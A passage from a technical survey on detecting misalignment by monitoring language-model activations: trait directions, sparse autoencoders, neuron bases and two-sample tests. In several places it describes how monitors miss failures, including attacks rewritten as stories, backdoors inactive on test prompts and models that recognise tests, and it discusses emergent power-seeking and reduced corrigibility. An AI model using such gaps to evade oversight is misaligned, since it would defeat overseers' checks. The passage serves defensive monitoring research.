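In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a closely related method, persona vectors. They used it to detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning. The method averages activations over the tokens of the model's responses instead of reading them at the end of the prompt. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) applies the same idea to long chats, using 400 responses per trait from Llama 3.1 8B to find directions for traits such as toxicity and empathy.

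Naming a direction doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Nghiem and colleagues checked this by steering each model along its directions and using another model to judge whether the responses changed as expected. On their scale, 0.5 means roughly no net effect. Llama scored 0.69 at the chosen layer, but Mistral scored only 0.52, so there is little evidence that these directions control Mistral's behaviour.

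### Detecting emergent misalignment

Nghiem and colleagues built their monitor to catch emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave dangerous advice in ordinary conversation. Testing for this usually requires generating and grading many answers at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), whereas the monitor needs only the activations from 115 prompts.

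It tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They ran the fine-tuning three times on each of seven datasets, with different random seeds, and saved 13 checkpoints per run.

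GPT-4o graded each checkpoint's answers to 72 open-ended questions. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned.

For each model, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a regressor that predicts the misalignment rate from the seven drifts. They calibrated it on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary mathematics problems, and a mostly benign mixture containing some harmful requests that the model was trained to fulfil. They then tested it on risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations.

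Of the 468 held-out checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of them (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989. The checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 0.4% to 3.6%.

The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the 6% crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It is therefore mainly useful for deciding when to run the resource-intensive behavioural test. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous.

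The held-out test was also easier than its three unseen datasets might suggest. The number sequences never made any model dangerous, so all 217 dangerous checkpoints came from the two datasets of bad advice. The calibration data already included bad medical advice.

### Traits against other directions

Any seven directions would capture more of the drift than one, so Nghiem and colleagues compared the seven trait directions with other sets of seven. Directions for neutral concepts, such as formality, humour and warmth, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. The top seven principal components of the drift missed 18.0%.

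The figures for traits, neutral concepts and random directions came from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The 18.0% for principal components came instead from ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients. The table shows how much the choice of regressor affects the figures.

| Features | Dimensions | Regressor | Missed | False alarms | AUROC |
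|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment traits | 7 | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Alignment traits | 7 | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Alignment traits | 7 | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Principal components | 7 | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Principal components | 7 | Random forest | 58.5% | 0.0% | 0.941 |
| SAE features | 256 | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| SAE features | 256 | Gradient boosting | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |
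| "Evil" persona vector | 1 | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Length of the drift | 1 | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 1 | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

With ridge regression, principal components did better than the traits overall, missing about as many dangerous checkpoints but raising far fewer false alarms. With a random forest, principal components missed more dangerous checkpoints than random directions did. The traits' large advantage therefore depends on a nonlinear regressor.

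The miss rate also depends on the alarm threshold. Gradient boosting ranked checkpoints almost as well from SAE features (AUROC 0.975) as from the traits (0.983), but with SAE features it missed 41.9% of the checkpoints it should have flagged, because its predicted rates were too low for the fixed 6% threshold. An operator with labelled data from the new setting could lower the threshold and catch many of these. The experiment is also a weak test of SAEs, since each had only 256 features and took a few seconds to train.

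Of the baselines, the length of the drift is closest to a general test for change, because it requires no choice of direction. It missed 24.0% of the dangerous checkpoints, fewer than the neutral concepts or the random directions missed. Monitoring a few directions chosen without good reason can evidently be worse than measuring the total change.

### Why the dominant axis is not enough

The seven drifts tend to be correlated. When Nghiem and colleagues applied PCA to the final drifts of the 48 calibration runs, one axis explained 78.6% of the variance. Along that axis, harmlessness and helpfulness fall while power-seeking rises.

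Part of the 78.6% comes from having chosen similar traits, whose directions overlap. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the real drifts with random ones of the same length, the top axis still explained up to 54.5% of the variance in 95% of trials. The real figure is clearly higher, so fine-tuning does seem to move the models in a shared direction.

A monitor that tracked only the dominant axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints because it could not detect differences along the other axes. For example, two Llama runs both moved about 0.49 along the dominant axis but drifted differently along the others. The run trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the run trained on subtle misinformation.

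The matched runs support the same conclusion with better controls. Nghiem and colleagues took prompts from a dataset about extreme sports, whose answers endorse reckless behaviour, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They trained each model separately on the reckless and the safe answers, with three seeds and the same prompts and settings. Models trained on the reckless answers had misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with at most 0.5% for those trained on the safe ones.

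Training on safe answers and training on reckless answers both moved the activations a long way. In Llama, safe training moved them 72% as far as reckless training did, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate only 21% as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. A test that only detects change would probably raise an alarm for both kinds of training. Across all 312 checkpoints, the seven-trait monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

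Monitoring more traits doesn't necessarily help. Using only the calibration data, Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time until only honesty was left. Monitoring honesty alone missed 2.8% of the 217 held-out dangerous checkpoints, far fewer than the dominant axis, though the miss rate doesn't measure false alarms. Monitoring harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed 63 of the 217, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. Those three traits have some of the largest weights in the dominant axis, so again the directions that move most are not the best ones to monitor.

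### The need for labelled failures

A two-sample test needs only a reference sample. The trait monitor also needs fine-tunes that went wrong, with a measured misalignment rate for each checkpoint, so that its regressor can learn which combinations of drift are dangerous. The monitor is therefore trained to detect a known kind of failure, and its results don't show how well a label-free test on the same seven directions would work.

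Nghiem and colleagues tested this dependence by withholding whole categories of data. When they removed all three bad-advice datasets from an enlarged calibration set and tested on those datasets, the monitor missed 7.6% of 316 dangerous checkpoints. This is good evidence that the signal carries over between kinds of harmful training. But when they also removed the reckless sports data, the miss rate rose to 68.0%.

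In two of the models, that collapse occurred because a random forest averages the values in its training data, so it cannot predict a rate above the highest one there. Without the sports data, Qwen and Gemma had no calibration checkpoints above 6%, so their monitors could not have raised an alarm whatever the activations were. Llama's monitor had three such checkpoints and also missed everything, while Mistral's had 65 and missed only 1.9%.

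Moving the monitor to a new setting caused other failures:

- **A larger model.** A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of Qwen 2.5 14B. Ridge regression missed 34.5%. On Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, the random forest missed none. Recalibrating on Qwen 14B's own labelled runs reduced its misses to 16.4%.
- **Full fine-tuning.** When training changed all the weights instead of using LoRA, the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.931, so most of the problem was the threshold.
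- **New wording.** Paraphrasing the system prompts used to extract the directions raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%, while the AUROC barely changed.
- **A model that was already misaligned.** The monitor never raised an alarm on these runs. After recalibration, it flagged every checkpoint at thresholds of up to 15%. At 22%, with "dangerous" redefined to match, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 10% of the rest.

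The last failure probably follows from measuring drift relative to the starting model. If that model is already misaligned, its drift is zero by definition, and further training may change little, so the reference sample has to come from a model whose behaviour the operator has checked by other means.

### Benign changes along named directions

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) independently tested the trait readings and found them sensitive but not specific. Kaplan fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all, and then applied Nghiem and colleagues' published code to the models. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, even though it did not make the model's answers more self-interested. This shift was about twice as large as the further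 shift that harmful answers added.

An operator who took the alarm literally would conclude that training on correct medical information had made the model power-seeking. Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating the seven traits as separate measures of behaviour. A reading is easier to interpret when compared with one from a benign fine-tune of the same size, but the comparison is still noisy. Kaplan found that two fine-tunes on the same data with different seeds could differ by about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would be much too small.

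Kaplan also found that when 75% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100% harmful answers. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest showed no detectable change, so an alarm based on this reading would have looked false. But with reasoning off, the model gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than a model trained on correct advice, so the alarm would have been correct.

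In live traffic, a change in the users can also shift activations along a named direction. The main direction in *The Assistant Axis* runs from a model's average activation when playing various characters to its average activation as a normal assistant. In simulated conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on this axis. Requests for coding help kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about AI consciousness moved them away from it. An influx of users seeking emotional support would therefore move the average position away from the assistant end, even if the model stayed the same.

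That shift would carry some information about the risk of harmful answers. The further a model had moved from the assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question that followed, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Limiting how far activations could move along the axis also reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks, which is evidence that the direction affects the models' behavior. But distance along the axis doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

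### Learned probes under changed inputs

A direction fitted to labelled examples of the failure itself, instead of to contrasting instructions, can still be unreliable when the inputs change. The simplest Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues tested failed on very long prompts and missed many cyberattack requests that had changed in other ways. The table shows the percentage of attacks missed by a linear probe that averages over tokens, by the selected probe with its 10-token window, and by Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request.

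| Attacks | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Better pooling nearly eliminated misses on known jailbreaks but barely helped when a model had rewritten the request as a story. This suggests that pooling helps when the harmful words are still there but surrounded by other text. If the request looks different, the probe needs either new training examples or a check by a second model. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest overall error by having Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, although the error bars were wide.

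A direction that works on one kind of input can fail on another even when the danger is the same. The prompts an unlabelled monitor uses to measure drift should therefore include long documents, multi-turn conversations and requests framed as fiction, with a separate reference sample for each.

### Failures that nobody named

The main objection to named directions is that they can reveal only failures that shift activations along them. Seven directions span at most seven of 4,096 dimensions, so they capture on average 0.17% of the squared length of a shift in a random direction. Detecting a random shift of 1 noise unit would take about 15,000 activations per batch, compared with 460 in the full space. If the monitor raises no alarm, the operator also cannot tell whether the model is safe or the list of traits is incomplete.

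One reply is that real failures do not shift activations in random directions. None of Nghiem and colleagues' traits mentions finance or sport, yet the monitor detected the effects of training on bad financial advice and reckless sports stories, because both had changed the model more broadly. Even a monitor using seven random directions caught 56% of the dangerous checkpoints, which suggests that emergent misalignment changes activations so widely that it is hard to miss entirely. This gives little reason to expect the monitor to catch narrow failures. A backdoor that stays inactive on all 115 test prompts might not change the activations on those prompts at all, and Nghiem and colleagues leave hidden backdoors and models that recognise tests to future work.

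Another option is to name normal behaviour instead of failures. The assistant axis does this, so it can detect a model moving away from its usual character in ways that nobody listed. It covers more failures but raises more alarms on harmless changes, and it still depends on the 275 characters used to build it. *The Assistant Axis* acknowledges that this set is probably incomplete and that a single direction may not capture some aspects of a model's character.

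An operator can also add a monitor whose directions come from the model instead of a list. *Watch the Weights* (2025) derives directions from the weight changes made during fine-tuning, then inspects the conversations that produce the most extreme values along them. In models trained to forget the Harry Potter books, many of those conversations were about Harry Potter, although nobody had specified what to look for. Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for the original and fine-tuned models together, can also reveal changes that nobody anticipated. But *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that such methods locate a change but don't describe in words what it means for alignment, so someone still has to interpret it.

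These methods also depend on the inputs. *Watch the Weights* can detect only behaviours that occur in the conversations it examines. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, it will miss the backdoor, and so would monitoring a list of named traits.

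## Learned features and directions fitted to the data

An operator can fit the monitored space to data instead of relying on a list of named traits. One way is to train a dictionary of features on the model's activations beforehand and test every feature in it. The other is to search for the space in which this week's window differs most from the reference sample. Training a dictionary takes a lot of computation, but every later test can then use its whole window for testing, whereas a search has to use part of each window to find the difference.

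### How a sparse autoencoder works

The motive for learning a dictionary is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If this is right, no set of perpendicular axes separates the concepts, but a larger set of overlapping directions might. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find that larger set. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates into $D$ feature values, where $D$ is much larger than $d$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

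$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d z+b_d.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat x$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. As Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) explain in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, training typically minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

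over a large sample of activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to exactly zero on any one token. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest values, and JumpReLU SAEs set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

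Gemma Scope is a collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, with roughly 16,000 to a million features per SAE. One SAE has 131,000 features, about 114 of which are active on an average token. To label a feature, researchers usually give a language model the texts that activate the feature most and ask for a short description.

### Testing one feature at a time

If a harmful change moves just one feature, testing each feature separately can detect it with far less data than a kernel test on the full space. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features with independent noise. Dividing a 5% false-alarm rate among them gives each test a false-alarm rate of about three in a million. Detecting a shift of 1 noise unit in a single feature with 80% power then takes about 61 activations per batch, compared with 460 for the kernel test in 4,096 dimensions. With a million features it takes about 79, because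 the detection threshold rises slowly as the number of tests grows.

The advantage disappears if the same shift is spread over many features, as this calculation for 16,384 independent features shows.

| Features that share the shift equally | Activations per batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61 |
| 10 | 260 |
| 23 | 460 |
| 100 | 1,300 |

Separate tests therefore pay off when the dictionary contains a feature close to the change, or a handful that together cover it.

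Real features are zero most of the time, so it often makes sense to compare how many conversations activate them. Suppose a feature for instructions on picking locks is active in one conversation in 1,000 in a very large reference sample. About one conversation in a window of 1,000 should then activate it. If nine or more do, the operator can raise an alarm, even after dividing the false-alarm rate among 16,384 features. The rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would hardly change the average activation, and a kernel test would probably miss it.

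The alarm also comes with a label and a list of conversations, whereas a large MMD shows only that something has changed. But labels can be misleading. When Shaheen and Mendelson examined why their detector accepted a news story about a Microsoft messaging server, they found that one of the largest contributions to its score involved a feature labelled "terms related to electron interactions and superconductivity". It is safer to read some of the conversations before acting on a label.

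### What the features leave out

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, leaving a remainder $e=x-\hat x$. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the best SAEs of the time usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but cautioned that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for converting worse predictions into an equivalent reduction in training compute.

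Some shifts in an activation leave its SAE features unchanged. On a token with 114 active features, the feature values depend on the activation only through 114 weighted sums. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 coordinates per activation, so there are at least 3,470 dimensions in which a shift can change the activation without changing any feature, as long as the shift is too small to switch on an inactive one. An SAE discards different directions on different tokens, whereas PCA always discards the same ones, so a small shift that the SAE features miss on one token may show up on another.

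Rare concepts are likely to be missing from the dictionary. If a concept appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens and contributes a vector of length $a$, learning it reduces the average squared error by at most about $pa^2$. This limit is 0.0001 for a concept with $a=10$ that appears on one token in a million, and 0.01, or 100 times more, for one with $a=1$ that appears on one token in a hundred. When the dictionary has limited room, training favours the common concept, even if the rare one, such as a plan to deceive the user, matters more for monitoring.

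The same applies to anything absent from the SAE's training data, including behaviour that a later fine-tune introduces. An operator can partly compensate by monitoring the length of $e$ as one more feature, since it should grow if activations move away from everything in the dictionary. Residual scores for image networks similarly use what PCA leaves out.

### Probes on features and on raw activations

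The clearest evidence that SAEs discard safety-relevant information comes from a 2025 Google DeepMind study. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts in which the user wants to do harm. The 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful requests, some of them inside jailbreaks, with ordinary ones. Some prompts contained harmful text in a harmless task, such as counting its words. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the probes had not seen.

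They compared four kinds of probe:

- Probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- Probes on one SAE feature could not fit even the training data.
- Probes on about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones.
- Probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ also did significantly worse on the new prompts than probes on the raw activations.

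The reconstruction result is the most informative for monitoring. A probe on $\hat x$ can use every direction in the reconstruction, so the restriction to a few features cannot explain its lower score. Most likely, some of the information about harmful intent was in the remainder $e$.

Smith and colleagues had trained their SAEs on ordinary web text, so they suspected that the SAEs lacked features specific to chat. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. They also suggested that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model. If so, a good dictionary would have no single feature for it, and a probe would have to combine many features.

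Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a much broader comparison, using 113 yes-or-no tasks that ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary kinds of probe. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes included and checked whether the test score improved.

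With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected by validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes did not help on average when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. Logistic regression on the raw activations did better than SAE probes when some labels were wrong or when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example because the text was translated or cartoon characters replaced historical figures.

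SAEs with more active features per token gave better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. We would expect this if information loss were the main problem. But better reconstruction does not guarantee better probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Some results favour SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work in which switching off SAE features was better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues regard this as a niche application, but they found SAEs useful for cleaning their own data. They used the features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. An operator could similarly use SAEs to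 work out why another test has raised an alarm.

Google DeepMind's team deprioritized SAE research after these results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction, moving away from trying to decompose networks completely and towards nearer-term safety work, including monitoring activations for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

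Both probing studies used labelled examples, which a monitor for unknown failures doesn't have. Without labels there is no way to find the direction that made the raw-activation probes so good. So although these studies show that SAEs lose information, a two-sample test might still do better on SAE features than on raw activations. In the quirky-model experiments, where the detectors had no labelled anomalies, SAE features did about as well as raw activations. The SAE baseline for detecting emergent misalignment did poorly, but it had only 256 features.

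### Tracking features through the layers

Shaheen and Mendelson use SAE features without labelled anomalies, to recognise text outside a system's intended scope. A bank's assistant, for example, might have to turn away requests for recipes. Their method learns only from in-scope text:

1. Run each text through Gemma 2 and encode the activations at every layer with that layer's SAE, which has about 16,000 features.
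2. Average each feature over the tokens, drop features that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest at each layer.
3. Count how often feature $i$ at one layer occurs together with feature $j$ at the next, and estimate the probability $p_\ell(j\mid i)$. A small constant added to every count keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero.
4. At each step between layers, pair each of a new text's ten features with each of the next layer's ten, and average the negative logarithm of the estimated probability over the 100 pairs. Improbable pairs give a high value. The anomaly score is the average of these values over all the steps.

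The transitions between layers add information. A simpler version only checked whether features or combinations of features had occurred on in-scope text. Its average AUROC was 0.845 for single features, 0.916 for pairs in adjacent layers, and 0.913 for sequences across three layers, so adding a third layer did not help.

The table compares the full method with a strong baseline on the 2-billion-parameter model. The baseline fine-tunes a copy of the model on in-scope text and measures how much higher a probability the copy assigns to each new text than the original does.

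| In-scope text | Out-of-scope text | SAE transitions | Fine-tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| One part of a news collection | The other parts (average of four) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Some voice-assistant requests (SNIPS) | Other requests | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 150 narrow kinds of request (CLINC150) | Anything else | 0.739 | 0.866 |

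The method clearly beat the baseline only on the news articles. The AUROC of 0.917 on film reviews makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice, because the threshold that caught 95% of the reviews also wrongly flagged 62% of the in-scope posts.

Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the weak result on CLINC150 to the resolution of the features. The 150 permitted kinds of request cover topics from banking to car repair, so together they activate a wide range of general features, and an out-of-scope request activates many of the same ones. The 9-billion-parameter model did better, at 0.836, which Shaheen and Mendelson attribute to its larger capacity. But it did worse than the smaller model on the news articles and the voice-assistant requests, so capacity can't be the whole explanation.

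When the method used the 32 largest coordinates of the raw activations instead of an SAE, its average AUROC on news articles fell from 0.912 to 0.753. This is weak evidence against monitoring raw activations, because the 32 largest coordinates would often include the same few massive ones whatever the text was about. A Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations would have been a fairer comparison.

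When business news was in scope, the technology stories the detector accepted most readily were about company earnings, such as "Gateway Reports Smaller Quarterly Loss". These mistakes show that it responded to subject matter rather than the dataset's labels. That is useful for keeping an assistant on topic, but in a safety monitor it would set off an alarm whenever users took up a new subject.

### Single neurons as features

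Some researchers now argue that a model's MLP neurons already form a usable dictionary. Unlike the axes of the residual stream, these neurons are not arbitrary, because each one applies a nonlinear function to its own input and rotating them would change what the model computes. Each neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

Interpretability researchers had mostly stopped using individual neurons as units of analysis because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) used this argument to justify learning features instead, citing a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

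Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread this evidence. The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself".

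Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these MLPs to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier.

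Other work partly supports them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

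#### Monitoring the raw neurons

If these claims hold up, an operator could get readable alarms without training an SAE or losing the information an SAE fails to reconstruct. The number of tests would be manageable. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. If each neuron were tested separately, about 76 activations per batch would be enough to detect a shift of 1 noise unit in a single neuron. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so counting these extreme activations may work better than comparing averages.

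*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests neurons directly on safety tasks. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training a classifier. These neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at detecting harmful text, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, a task similar to monitoring for changed weights.

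However, a neuron with one clear output can still be ambiguous for monitoring. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron adds one concept at a time, so it is consistent with their 1% figure. But if it became more active over a week of traffic, the operator would not know whether the increase came from users asking about password cracking or about the Gospel.

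Monitoring neuron activations can also miss a change in the weights. If a fine-tune alters only the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, the neuron fires exactly as before. Neurons in later layers may react to the altered vector, but if the neuron is in the last layer, the change affects no neuron activations.

Readability may also decline as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the post reports a share of 12% when it ranks all the active neurons together. If a harmful change altered even 1% of the 286,000 neurons, the operator would have to interpret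 2,860 of them, and each might change too little to pass a strict per-neuron threshold.

### Fitting the space to the two samples

An SAE's features stay the same whatever the new window contains. A classifier two-sample test, such as the domain classifier in *Failing Loudly*, instead trains a classifier to distinguish the window's activations from reference activations, and raises an alarm if it does better than chance on held-out examples. With 1,000 held-out activations, half from each set, its accuracy must exceed roughly 52.6% to raise an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate.

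Deep kernels apply the same idea to the MMD. In 2020 Feng Liu, Wenkai Xu and colleagues proposed a kernel that contains a neural network $\phi$:

$$k(x,y)=\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y))+\varepsilon\bigr]\,q(x,y).$$

Here $\kappa$ and $q$ are Gaussian kernels and $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. The network can learn to discard directions that contain only noise and to stretch those in which the batches differ. The factor $q$ compares the original activations, so the test stays somewhat sensitive to differences that the network discards.

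The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the reference sample and the new window into a training half and a test half each.
2. On the training halves, adjust the network, the bandwidths and $\varepsilon$ to maximise the estimated power.
3. Freeze the kernel and compute the MMD on the test halves.
4. Run the usual permutation test, shuffling only the test halves.

For step 2, the method needs a formula for power that it can improve by small adjustments. When the batches differ and $n$ is large, the estimate of the squared MMD is approximately Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$ that depends on the kernel. The power is then

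$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma_k}-\frac{c}{\sqrt n\,\sigma_k}\right),$$

where $c/n$ is the alarm threshold. As $n$ grows, the first term dominates, so the method maximises the ratio $\mathrm{MMD}^2/\sigma_k$. Maximising the MMD alone would not work, because multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies the squared MMD by 100 without making the test any better. It leaves the ratio unchanged.

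#### Why the test needs fresh data

A search over thousands of dimensions will always find some direction in which two batches differ, even if nothing has changed. Suppose both batches contain 500 activations from the same distribution, with 4,096 coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between the batch means will average $2\times4{,}096/500$, or about 16.4, so the batches will seem to differ by about 4 standard deviations along the line joining their means. An operator who fitted that direction and tested it on the same activations with an ordinary threshold would get a false alarm every time.

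Without a shift, the expected difference along that direction is zero on fresh activations. Once the kernel is fixed, the test halves are exchangeable if nothing has changed, so the permutation test has its normal false-alarm rate however badly the network has overfitted. All tokens from one conversation have to stay in the same half, or the network can memorise a conversation in training and then be tested on other tokens from it.

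Refitting the kernel after every shuffle would also control the false-alarm rate and would use all the data. But with 500 shuffles, the operator would have to train 501 networks.

#### The cost in small windows

Splitting leaves half the data for finding a direction and half for testing it. The simplest version uses the difference between the two training means as the direction. With $m$ training activations per batch and equal noise in all $d$ directions, the squared cosine of the angle between the fitted and true directions is about

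$$\frac{\Psi^2}{\Psi^2+2d/m},$$

where $\Psi$ is the length of the shift in noise units. The table compares a test along the fitted direction with the Gaussian-kernel test, which uses the whole window, for $\Psi=1$ and $d=4{,}096$.

| Activations per batch | Power, fitted direction | Power, kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 460 | 55% | 80% |
| 650 | 80% | 96% |

Fitting a direction does worse than the kernel test at every size here, and needs about 40% more data to reach 80% power. No test can guarantee more power than the kernel test against a mean shift when the noise is equal everywhere. A neural network has many more parameters than a single direction, so it can do even worse on a small window, as the domain classifier in *Failing Loudly* did with 100 images.

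A fitted space helps more when a fixed kernel is poorly suited to the change. If one massive coordinate holds most of the variance, a deep kernel can learn to ignore it. A deep kernel might also detect the backdoor in the earlier example, which changed only the correlation between two directions, though finding one pair among 8.4 million would take a lot of data.

One way to avoid splitting the window is to learn the representation from other data. Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, use a network that they trained on separate images and then compare the average outputs for the two groups. Their statistic is

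$$S=\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2,$$

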